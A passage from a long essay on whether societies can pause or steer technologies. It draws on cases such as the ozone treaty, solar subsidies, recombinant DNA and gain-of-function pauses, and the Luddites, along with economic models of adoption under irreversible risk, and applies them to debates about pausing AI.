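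The original treaty only required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As evidence of harm grew and substitutes improved, governments tightened it to require a full phase-out, first by 2000 and then by 1996. Poorer countries got ten extra years and a fund to pay for the change. Members also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. Every member state of the United Nations eventually joined.

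The world has since phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. In 2023 a UN-backed scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. The treaty has had at least one serious breach. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Anyone with a good enough instrument could measure CFCs in the air, whereas the members of the Biological Weapons Convention had no way to prove that the Soviet Union was cheating.

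People often attribute the treaty's success to the small number of producers and the availability of substitutes. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It started looking for substitutes in the 1970s, largely stopped around 1980 when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed when regulation seemed likely again. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. A large firm with a patented alternative could expect to gain from a rule that closed the market for a cheap product anyone could make.

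But DuPont's behaviour suggests that the threat of regulation helped to create the substitutes, and in 1987 several important uses still had no good replacement. Some of the first replacements still damaged the ozone layer, though less, and others were powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to cut back. Collingridge would have recognised this pattern of correcting one mistake after another. Each correction was affordable because a fridge works in much the same way with a different fluid inside it.

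### Solar power

Governments can also steer a technology by making an alternative cheaper. Scientists advising President Johnson warned him in 1965 that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could change the climate. In 1990, well before solar power made economic sense for anyone connected to the grid, Germany passed a law requiring utilities to buy renewable electricity at a price linked to what consumers paid.

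A second German law, in 2000, was far more generous. It guaranteed owners of solar panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the price of ordinary electricity. Germany had about 0.1 gigawatts of solar capacity when the law passed and more than 30 by the end of 2012. Spain, Italy and others introduced similar schemes, and Chinese manufacturers built very large factories to meet the demand.

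The price of solar panels fell by about 97 per cent between 1980 and 2012. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) attributes about 60 per cent of that decline to policies that enlarged the market, which gave firms a reason to do research and build bigger factories. Panels become cheaper as people buy more of them, but people also buy more panels when they are cheap. To separate the causes, the study broke the cost of a panel into parts, such as the amount of silicon, its price, the panel's efficiency and the size of the factory, and examined what had changed each one. Research was the most important cause over the whole period, with economies of scale nearly matching it after 2001.

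In *Beyond the learning curve* (2006), Gregory Nemet also found that larger factories and more efficient panels mattered most in the period up to 2001, but he gave much less weight to manufacturing experience itself. Together, these results suggest that buying panels helped mainly by justifying large factories and research, so a small scheme would probably have achieved little. This fits Arthur's model, in which only a large subsidy can overcome an established rival's lead and transform the market.

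Solar subsidies therefore pass all three tests of steering if the goal was cheap solar power. They were intended to lower the cost, the lower cost has outlasted many of the subsidies, and private buyers probably would not have paid for the expansion. If the goal was to move electricity generation away from fossil fuels, they have only partly succeeded. In 2024, solar supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity and fossil fuels still almost 60 per cent. Making an alternative cheaper does not remove the old technology, especially when total demand is growing.

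Subsidies were also expensive, and German households paid for them through their electricity bills. But panel owners, installers and manufacturers benefited from the subsidies and had an interest in keeping them, so entrenchment began to help the policy, which it had previously hindered.

### Social media

Concern about social media and children became prominent much more recently. In 2017 the psychologist Jean Twenge argued in *The Atlantic* that smartphones and social media were damaging teenagers' mental health. Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, which required online services to consider children's interests in their design, took effect in 2020 and gave companies a year to comply.

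The code and wider public pressure partly steered products that were already in wide use. In 2021 YouTube switched off automatic playback for users under 18, TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening, and Instagram made new accounts private by default for under-16s. But these changes left alone the feeds and recommendations that keep people watching, which is how the companies earn their money. The changes also worked only if a company knew how old its users were. Ofcom, the British regulator, reported in 2022 that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had an account that listed them as an adult. In the United States, a federal judge blocked a Californian law modelled on the British code.

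Australia's parliament passed a law in November 2024 to keep younger teenagers off social media, about a week after the government introduced it. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. A company that fails to do so risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. Denmark and Malaysia announced plans for a similar limit before Australia's took effect, and France's lower house voted for one in January 2026.

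Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026, according to the first official figures. Australia has only about 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, so many children must have had several accounts. Companies responded to the rule, but children may not have spent less time on social media. They can open a new account with a false age, borrow a parent's, watch some videos without logging in, or move to an app that the rule doesn't cover. It will take even longer to find out whether mental health has improved, because it changes slowly and for many reasons.

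Even before the ban, researchers disagreed about what it could achieve. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames phones and social media for much of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression since about 2012. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, replies that most of the evidence consists of weak correlations, and that teenagers who are already troubled may use social media more. If she is right, the ban could work as intended and still do little for teenagers' health.

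The turn to bans somewhat supports the claim that stopping is easier than steering. Legislators who had argued for years about feeds, defaults and algorithms could agree on an age limit in a week, and parents could understand it at once. Schelling would have expected this, since "nobody under 16" is a much clearer line than "less addictive design". School districts that banned phones found the same thing.

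Although the Australian rule is easier to pass, it is not easier to enforce, because platforms have to estimate their users' ages. That means changing the product and deciding how many mistakes to tolerate. Companies, rather than children, are responsible for making the ban work, so halting use by one group depends on steering the technology for everyone. The rule is also itself a form of steering, since it restricts who uses social media while still allowing adults and older teenagers to use it. It is evidence that politicians prefer simple prohibitions, but not yet that such prohibitions work better than design rules.

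### The conditions under which steering worked

| Technology | First serious warning | First binding measure | Years between | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car safety, United States | 1930s, from physicians | 1966 law | About 30 | Deaths per mile down by about 80 per cent by 2025, partly for other reasons |
| Leaded petrol | 1924, refinery deaths | 1973, national limits in the United States | 49 | No legal sale for road vehicles after 2021 |
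| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974, Molina and Rowland | 1978, aerosol ban in the United States (treaty in 1987) | 4 (13 to the treaty) | About 99 per cent phased out |
| Solar power | 1965, climate warning | 1990, German purchase law | 25 | Panel costs down by about 97 per cent from 1980 to 2012 |
| Social media and children | 2017, Twenge | 2020, British design code | 3 (8 to the Australian ban) | 4.7 million accounts removed or restricted, effect on health unknown |

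Other starting dates are defensible. Dating the warning about cars to Nader's first article on the subject, in 1959, would cut the delay to seven years. But even with later starting dates, steering an established technology usually took decades, and people kept dying in the meantime. It is fairer to say that steering tends to come late than that it fails, and this is what Collingridge meant by "costly and slow".

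A good substitute seems to have mattered most. Unleaded petrol, new refrigerants and cars with seat belts let people carry on as before at a modest extra cost. Solar power was not yet a good substitute in 1990, so governments had to pay to make it one. Social media is the hardest case because the features that may harm teenagers also hold their attention, which the companies sell to advertisers. A version without those features would be less profitable. Von Neumann's objection that the useful and the harmful are too close together to separate applies far better here than to petrol.

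Having few producers makes a technology easier to steer, but much less than people assume. Regulators could deal with a handful of American carmakers and a few large chemical firms, and DuPont's change of position made the ozone treaty easier to tighten. But a few companies also dominate social media, and regulators have had much more trouble with them. Concentration gives governments clear targets for regulation, but it also gives the industry money to fight back, as the carmakers did when they beat NHTSA in court. Solar power, by contrast, had many producers, and its costs fell as they competed to supply a subsidised market.

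Being able to measure the harm also helped. Blood tests, ozone readings and death certificates gave campaigners evidence that industry found hard to dismiss, and later showed whether a rule was working. Measurement alone was not enough, since Americans had been counting road deaths for more than half a century before Congress acted. But without it a government struggles to tell whether its rules work, and Australia may face that problem for years.

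Rules about a product have mostly been easier to enforce than rules about its use. Once refiners stopped adding lead to gasoline, drivers had no chance to be careless with it. Requiring seat belts in cars, however, achieved little until states also required people to wear them, and that rule worked partly because police officers can see whether someone is wearing a belt. The rule requiring seat-belt interlocks applied to the product too, but it failed because the interlocks annoyed drivers every time they got in the car. The best rules of either kind required little of ordinary people. Such rules are hard to design for a social network that children want to join because their friends are on it.

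Five well-known cases cannot show how often steering succeeds, partly because successes are more likely to become well known. But they do weaken the idea that halting and steering are competing approaches. The two most complete successes, lead and CFCs, were total bans on one harmful component of a technology that people kept using. These bans had the clear line that makes a halt easy to agree on, and because engineers could replace the component, governments did not have to make people drive less or use less cooling.

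## Can a society pause a technology until it is ready?

Governments meant the bans on leaded petrol and CFCs to last. A conditional pause is harder to carry out, because somebody has to judge when the conditions are met and then let the technology go ahead. In July 2026 Robin Hanson argued that nobody has held back a big change until it seemed good and then allowed it. Societies have blocked big changes, he wrote, and outside forces have later unblocked some of them. He added that committees with the power to hold changes back have "typically just blocked change indefinitely".

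An older argument by Hanson suggests why. Writing against a proposal that humanity stop and reflect for centuries before making irreversible choices, he predicted that people would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. The pause would also be the default, so if ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could block the change, and the pause might last forever.

A reader of Overcoming Bias objected to the example of nuclear energy because the United States still had 94 working reactors and China 63. The reply was that nuclear energy's potential was vastly larger. American nuclear power is a poor test of whether a society can pause a technology until it is ready, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission never announced that it was holding the technology back until some condition was met. Pauses that were meant to be temporary offer better evidence.

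### Recombinant DNA

The best-known of these pauses concerned recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. The signers feared that an altered gut bacterium might escape and infect people. Their request had no legal force, but scientists seem to have respected it.

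In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead, with precautions to match the estimated danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of laboratory containment, required weakened bacteria for the riskier experiments and still prohibited the most dangerous ones. NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed its advance approval. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by altered bacteria.

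Researchers used these years to make the work safer and to find out how dangerous it was. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss bred a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, under the strictest containment they had, and reported in 1979 that the danger was far smaller than people had feared.

A smaller pause began in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, when the city council asked Harvard and MIT to suspend the riskier experiments. A board of local residents, most of them without scientific training, spent several months hearing evidence. It recommended letting the work proceed with a few extra safeguards, and in February 1977 the council agreed.

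Both episodes come close to what Hanson says has not happened, and the technology they held back went on to transform biology and medicine. But recombinant DNA was unusually easy to pause. Scientists stopped their own work and badly wanted to get back to it, no products were on sale yet, and NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants. The Asilomar meeting also left deliberate misuse largely off its agenda. A committee full of people who want to resume their work is unlikely to block a technology forever, but it may well let the work resume too soon, and the good safety record since then may be partly luck.

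### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new properties. The disputed kind makes viruses or bacteria deadlier or better at spreading, usually to learn how a pandemic might start. In January 2012, after two teams had altered bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets through the air, flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but did not resume it until a year later.

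In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent or more transmissible in mammals. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but NIH later allowed ten of them to continue. It ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects one at a time. Reviewers later approved two bird flu projects. The pause thus ended once officials had a way to judge the experiments, although nobody had shown that they were safe and scientists still disagreed about whether they were worth the risk.

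The argument grew much fiercer after covid, which some people believe began with an engineered virus. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. They took more than 14 months, and part of the pause then became a ban. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". In the NIH statement *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function work.

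The ban applies to federal money, so it does not cover research funded by private investors. A Chinese news report, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), lists some of the seven kinds of work that have lost funding, including making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade the immune system, and recreating extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu virus. The policy also bars funding for "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones.

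Less clear cases, classed as "potential" gain-of-function research, can still get funding once the institution has weighed the risks and benefits and an independent, government-wide body has reviewed the work, according to the law-firm summary *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (Mondaq, 2026). That body would have roughly the power Hanson describes, at least over individual projects. The body is too new to have a record, and agencies had until November 2026 to publish their guidance.

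Huxiu reports that the 40 projects suspended in 2025 are still suspended. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so critics doubt that the policy should cover them. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control of this research, said that the policy could prove too lax or too strict.

The later pause looks more like Hanson's pattern than the earlier one does. But a pause can succeed even if it turns into a ban, for example if a committee waits, looks at the evidence and concludes that recreating the 1918 flu will never be worth the risk. To use such a case as support for Hanson, one would have to show that the committee would have refused regardless of the evidence.

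### Approval before use

Most rich countries pause every new medicine by default. Since 1962, American companies have had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. Under the previous law, a medicine could go on sale unless the agency objected within a set time. Roughly nine in ten drugs that companies start testing in people never win approval, but the FDA still approves about 50 new drugs a year.

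Fear of blame should make the FDA refuse far more often than that. Deadlines partly counter this tendency. When a company applies, the agency has to decide by a date, usually less than a year away, that it agreed to in return for fees. Patients also push back. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists demanded faster access to experimental drugs. The system still holds back some new drugs. Sam Peltzman, the critic of car safety rules, found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the 1962 law, though the law was probably not the only cause.

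Regulators can also pause a product that people already rely on. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, and aviation authorities around the world grounded the plane within days of the second. Investigators found that a faulty reading from a single sensor could make the plane's software push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration required Boeing to rewrite the software and airlines to retrain pilots, and let the plane fly again after 20 months. Europe followed two months later, but Chinese airlines did not resume flights until 2023.

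Japan did something similar with its nuclear reactors, which had produced more than a quarter of its electricity. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, most reactors that closed for routine maintenance did not get permission to restart. A new regulator set stricter standards in 2013, and the first reactor to meet them restarted in August 2015. By the end of 2024, 14 reactors were back in service. The regulator had refused one because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, and owners had permanently closed many others because they thought upgrades would cost too much. Germany and Italy decided to have no reactors because of the same accident, so Japan is good evidence that a committee can pause even nuclear power, Hanson's own example, and then allow it again.

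### Were these changes big enough?

A single drug or aircraft model is not a big change in Hanson's sense. The FDA has never had to decide whether to allow modern medicine as a whole, and airlines could fly other aircraft while the 737 MAX was grounded. But a big change can arrive as a series of small products. Medicine has changed enormously since 1962, even though nearly every new drug Americans have taken since then needed FDA approval first.

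Recombinant DNA and Japan's reactors are larger cases, and they show that Hanson's claim, as he stated it, is too strong. They are much weaker evidence about his actual subject, a worldwide pause on AI. He added that a committee able to enforce such a pause would need frighteningly large powers. By contrast, NIH needed only its control of grants, and Japan's regulator needed only the power to license a few dozen reactors that nobody could hide.

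Some conditional pauses also fit Hanson's description well. In 1976 California prohibited new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. Half a century later there is still no permanent site for it. Wisconsin and Kentucky repealed similar laws in 2016 and 2017 without waiting for the condition to be met, which is the kind of outside force Hanson had in mind.

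Commercial whaling was an old industry, but the moratorium on it is one of the few conditional pauses to have covered most of the world. The International Whaling Commission voted for it in 1982 and promised to reassess whale stocks by 1990 and consider setting new catch limits. In 1994 the commission accepted a cautious method its scientists had devised for calculating safe catches, but it has never used the method to allow commercial whaling. By 1994 many member countries opposed whaling on principle, so no assessment of stocks would have satisfied them. Norway resumed whaling anyway, and Japan left the commission in 2019.

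A pause seems most likely to end because its condition has been met when the people who want it to end can meet that condition themselves, and when whoever judges the result has to give an answer. Boeing could rewrite its own software, and a drug company can run its own trials. But a Californian utility could not make the federal government open a waste site, and whalers could not meet a condition that their opponents no longer cared about. Every pause that ended well also had a powerful group waiting for it to end. AI would have many such groups, which makes an endless pause less likely than Hanson fears and an early end more likely.

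### Does waiting teach anything?

Hanson's second objection is that people learn about AI mostly by using it, so they would learn little during a pause. A reader of Overcoming Bias wrote more bluntly that "you can't learn while you're paused". If so, even a committee willing to end a pause would know no more at the end than at the beginning.

Suppose that full adoption of a technology yields 10 in each of two periods but carries a 20 per cent chance of a loss of 100 in the second, and that nobody can undo the adoption. The expected value is 10 + 10 − 20 = 0. Society could instead wait for one period or run a trial at a tenth of the scale.

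| Choice in the first period | First period | Second period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully | 10 | 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10 | 0 |
| Wait, and find out whether the technology is dangerous | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 0, because adopting would be worth −10 | 0 |
| Run a reversible trial that reveals the danger | 1 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 9 |
| Run the same trial, but with no way to undo it | 1 | 8 − 0.2 × 9 = 6.2 | 7.2 |

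Waiting is worth 8 if it reveals the danger, because society then adopts the technology only when it is safe. If it reveals nothing, it is worth no more than full adoption. The reversible trial is the best option, which gives some support to Collingridge's preference for technologies whose mistakes are easy to undo. The FDA system also works this way, since a clinical trial is a small and mostly reversible use of a drug.

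In practice a pause would reveal some dangers and miss others. If waiting exposed a dangerous technology only 80 per cent of the time, the value of waiting would drop from 8 to 4.4. Below about 56 per cent, waiting would be worth nothing, because the risk would still be too high to adopt the technology even if no danger had been found. Even if waiting were certain to reveal the truth, it would be better than adopting at once only if the chance of the loss were above about 11 per cent. At 5 per cent, adopting at once would be worth 15 and waiting at most 9.5.

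People can also use a pause to make a technology safer. Suppose that waiting reveals nothing, but engineers use the time to cut the chance of the loss from 20 per cent to 5. Adopting in the second period is then worth 10 − 5 = 5. Most of the 737 MAX's 20-month grounding, for example, went into fixing a fault that investigators had identified early on. Some AI companies likewise said that they paused in 2026 because they needed time to add safeguards. Hanson's objection does not apply to this use of a pause, though engineers may not know whether a safeguard works if they cannot test it in use.

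### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast a society should adopt a technology like this when it can choose when each industry adopts it. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster. If it does, each sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability at that point, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

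A sector should switch to the new technology once its gain from doing so exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back if a disaster occurs. That expected loss is μ × λ × η × the size of the loss, where μ is the current estimate of the probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly chance of it arriving if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. In the paper's numerical example these start at 0.2, 0.05 and 0.5, so a sector that adopts at the start has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of facing a disaster and being unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, which falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after 20 years and about 3 per cent after 40.

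The best policy is therefore to adopt gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and speeding up as confidence grows. In the example, the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

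Faster improvement in a technology calls for slower adoption, but only when the possible damage is large. This is partly because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. Also, when a technology improves very quickly, most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay would sacrifice few of them, while a disaster could destroy nearly all of them. In sectors where the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

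In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Their example is AI-made disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax can't correct the order, so they consider separate taxes for each sector, or a rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a certain date. These policies are closer to slowing and steering the technology than to a general pause.

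The figures of 40 and 60 years are much less reliable than the argument behind them. Acemoglu and Lensman set the chance of a disaster at 20 per cent, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers, to allow for lesser harms. They also assumed that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so adopting it early brings almost no gain. If it were twice as good from the first day and improved by 2.6 per cent a year, then under the same formula about a quarter of sectors would adopt it immediately and the rest within roughly 23 years.

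In the model, the new technology also keeps improving whether or not anyone uses it. Real technologies often improve because people buy them, as solar panels did, so waiting usually has a bigger downside than the model implies. The model is also little help in judging a pause on development, because it delays only the use of a technology while others keep improving it.

### When harms appear only in use

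The assumption that matters most for Hanson's objection is that society learns at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can often recognise misuse before a technology is widespread, but they acknowledge that society might learn more from early adoption. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes the opposite. In his two-period model, people can discover harm only by using the technology, and greater use makes discovery more likely.

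If society can undo adoption, the advice is reversed. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 per period and has a 20 per cent chance of causing damage of 60 per period. Using it for one period has an expected loss of 2. But if full use reveals whether the technology is harmful, society can then drop it if it is and keep it if it is safe. The expected gain is then 8 in the second period and 6 overall. Society should therefore adopt the technology despite the expected loss in the first period, because of what it will learn.

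If adoption can't be undone, the best choice depends on what a society would have done with no chance to learn about the technology. A society inclined to adopt it should hold back somewhat, while one inclined to refuse may have reason to try it a little. Gans therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that irreversibility can justify caution, but disagrees with them about whether people learn just by waiting.

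The right assumption depends on the technology. Gans points out that laboratory tests work when what they test behaves much the same outside the laboratory, as drugs and building materials mostly do. They work badly when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once everyone has it. The scientists at Asilomar worried about dangers that a laboratory can measure, which helps explain why they learned so much from their pause.

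AI has dangers of both kinds. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps with making a weapon, but not what happens to schools when every pupil has a model. A pause on training more capable models would leave existing models in use, so people would keep learning from them, but they could not observe how unbuilt models behave. Hanson's objection is strong if more capable models will behave in new ways, but much weaker if current models already show the problems the next ones will have.

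In *Technology Speed Limits*, the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning at once. They model a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology that nobody can scale back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it either gains more than society if the technology is good or loses less if it is bad. They prove that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the technology may grow in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. A pause is a period in which the cap does not rise.

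A speed limit works even though the regulator knows less than the firm. A firm that privately learns of a danger may choose to go slower than the limit, and in the model this never leaves society worse off than if the regulator had set the pace itself. The proof also bears on Hanson's doubt that a committee would ever lift a pause. It shows that among the policies that guard equally well against the worst case, only the speed limit is one the regulator will never later have reason to replace. The regulator can therefore be expected to raise the limit when the news is good, without being held to a promise, because doing so is in its own interest.

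That result depends on Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumption that the regulator wants what society wants and can enforce the cap on everyone. A regulator that takes the blame for every accident and gets little credit for the benefits would set the cap too low and be slow to raise it. A firm waiting for permission would find that hard to tell from an indefinite block.

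## Could anyone have steered the Industrial Revolution?

The pauses described so far each concerned something fairly narrow, such as a drug, an aircraft or a kind of experiment, and somebody usually had the authority to refuse it. Nobody had that authority over the Industrial Revolution, which moved much of Britain's manufacturing from cottages to factories between roughly 1760 and 1840. People who compare AI with the Industrial Revolution disagree about whether anyone at the time could have made it turn out differently.

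### The Englishman in 1780

In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel raised his doubts about leverage in reply to an argument that he thinks draws many people to work on AI. It has three premises:

1. What matters most is how our actions affect future generations.
2. Technology will probably make the future very different from the present.
3. AI is likely to cause larger changes than most other technologies.

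People conclude that working on AI is a good way to get leverage over the future. Garfinkel largely accepts the premises of this argument but not its conclusion. An Englishman in 1780 could have made the same argument about industrial machinery, and his premises would have been true. But Garfinkel thinks it is unclear whether the Englishman could have done much to make industrialisation go well for people living today. The argument needs a further premise, that somebody has leverage over the technology.

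In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel suggested that someone hoping to steer the Industrial Revolution might have tried to influence which country took the lead, or to help inventions spread faster. But Britain's dominance had faded considerably 200 years later, and he thought the institutions of the time might have been very hard to change. He added that he had not thought much about the question.

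The example is enough for Garfinkel's argument, because one plausible counterexample shows that a conclusion doesn't follow. It is much weaker evidence that nobody in 1780 had any leverage, since it relies on how hard it is to think of something useful they could have done. His standard is also very demanding. The effect has to last to the present day, so someone could have steered industrialisation for fifty years and still not met it.

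People at the time could have tried to steer the machines, who gained from them, or the long-run future. Many tried to influence the first two, but nobody seems to have planned for the twenty-first century.

### Breaking machines

In 1780, some English spinners accepted machinery but wanted to steer it toward the kind that left them in charge of their own work. The year before, rioters in Lancashire had destroyed large spinning machines but spared spinning jennies small enough to use in a cottage. The spinners told a parliamentary committee that jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor", while the patent machines used in factories mostly belonged to the rich (quoted in Acemoglu and Johnson 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*).

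They failed, partly because factory spinning was far more productive. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work by hand, but by about 1795 it took 300 hours with machines. The riots against spinning machines then stopped, because cheap yarn created so much work for handloom weavers that spinners who lost their jobs could move into weaving.

The machine-breakers of 1811 to 1816, known as Luddites, had no such escape. In Nottinghamshire they attacked stocking frames, machines that knitters had used for two centuries. They mainly objected to employers who cut rates or used wide frames to make shoddy stockings. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Some employers raised their rates for a while. In 1812 the knitters also got the House of Commons to pass a bill regulating the trade, but the Lords rejected it. In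 Yorkshire, the workers who finished woollen cloth wanted to keep out machines that did their job.

The government sent about 12,000 troops to the areas where Luddites were breaking machines and made frame-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 it hanged 17 men at York. Despite the Luddites' attacks, the number of mechanically driven shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to more than 1,400 in 1817. By then, most of the county's cloth finishers had too little work or none. In 1816 Luddites wrecked John Heathcoat's lace factory in Loughborough, and he moved his business and its jobs to Devon.

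Machine-breaking had more effect on threshing machines. Farm labourers destroyed hundreds of them in 1830, and Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the same scale. A threshing machine saved a farmer little, because winter labour was cheap and local taxes had to support unemployed labourers. Workers could therefore slow the adoption of a machine that was barely worth having, but not of one that cut costs as drastically as the spinning machines had.

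### Keeping the machines in Britain

Parliament tried for nearly 150 years to keep the gains from machinery in Britain, which is close to Garfinkel's suggestion of influencing which country led. It banned the export of stocking frames in the 1690s and later extended the ban to other textile machinery and tools for the metal trades. From 1718 it also restricted the emigration of skilled workers.

Artisans left Britain despite the ban on their emigration. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and had spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) cites a cutler, Samuel Mearbeck, who amused customs officers in Boston by explaining why he felt free to swear a false oath to leave. In 1824 a parliamentary committee concluded that it was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to stop determined artisans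 from going abroad, according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament. Parliament repealed the ban that year.

Machines were not much easier to hold back. According to Hansard, customs officers had trouble telling prohibited machinery from permitted machinery. Smugglers could also ship a machine in pieces. William Gladstone, moving the repeal of the export ban in 1843, said that when officers seized some of the parts, they could rarely find a buyer except the original owner, who then exported them after all. He argued that the ban had failed to keep machinery in Britain and had driven foreign customers to Belgian machine-makers, whose exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though 1838 was an exceptional year.

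Smuggling costs can reconcile these claims, which seem to conflict. Charles Babbage, in a passage reprinted by HackerNoon, put the cost of insuring smuggled machinery at 30 to 40 per cent. A British machine worth £100 would then have cost a foreign buyer at least £130 to £140. Gladstone put the price of an equally good Belgian machine at 20 to 30 per cent above the British price, or £120 to £130. The ban therefore worked like a tariff that protected foreign machine makers but was too low to stop foreigners from buying British machines.

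By the end, the ban brought very little benefit even where it worked. Gladstone calculated that a foreign manufacturer who bought British machines legally would save only 5 to 10 per cent after paying for transport and import duties. Opponents of repeal had estimated that machinery made up no more than 5 per cent of the value of the finished goods, so the saving was at most a quarter to a half of one per cent of that value. Gladstone was arguing for repeal, so he had reason to choose figures that made the ban look bad. But Jeremy, working from government records, also found that the controls became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. They probably slowed the spread of machinery in their early decades, but they also helped to create a competing industry, which lawmakers had not foreseen.

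### The Factory Acts

Reformers had more success changing how factory owners used their machines. Earlier laws to protect children in cotton mills had achieved little because nobody was paid to enforce them. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited those under 13 to 48 hours a week, and appointed four inspectors.

Four inspectors, even with a few assistants, could not watch several thousand mills. Britain did not register births nationally until 1837, so a doctor often had to guess a child's age. Fines were low, and the magistrates who imposed them were sometimes mill owners. The share of cotton-mill workers who were under 13 still fell from about 13 per cent in 1835 to about 5 per cent in 1838. An Act of 1844 then allowed children as young as eight to work half days if they also went to school, and the share had climbed back to 14 per cent by 1874.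 The laws shortened children's hours but did not keep children out of mills for good.

The 1844 Act also required guards on dangerous machinery, one of the few rules that changed the equipment itself. In 1847 Parliament limited women and teenagers to ten hours of work a day. Men's hours mostly fell too, as campaigners had hoped, because few mills could run without women and teenagers. Some owners evaded the law by employing people in relays, and in 1850 Parliament closed most of that loophole in exchange for allowing an extra half-hour of work a day.

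The reformers predicted the effects of these laws much better than their opponents did. The economist Nassau Senior warned in 1837 that a ten-hour day would ruin the industry, but it did not. He had argued that a mill earned its entire net profit in the last hour of work. By then, though, the reformers had half a century of factory life to learn from, which the Englishman of 1780 lacked.

The Factory Acts also lasted. Parliament extended them to other industries in the 1860s, and Britain still has workplace safety inspectors. It is harder to say whether the improvement would have happened anyway. The economist Clark Nardinelli has argued that child labour in textiles was already declining because of new machinery and rising incomes. Prussia restricted child labour in 1839, France in 1841 and Massachusetts in 1842. If they were all responding to the same conditions, Britain would probably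 have passed a law eventually, whoever campaigned for it. The laws would then still count as successful steering by governments, but individual reformers would have had less influence.

### Did power decide who gained?

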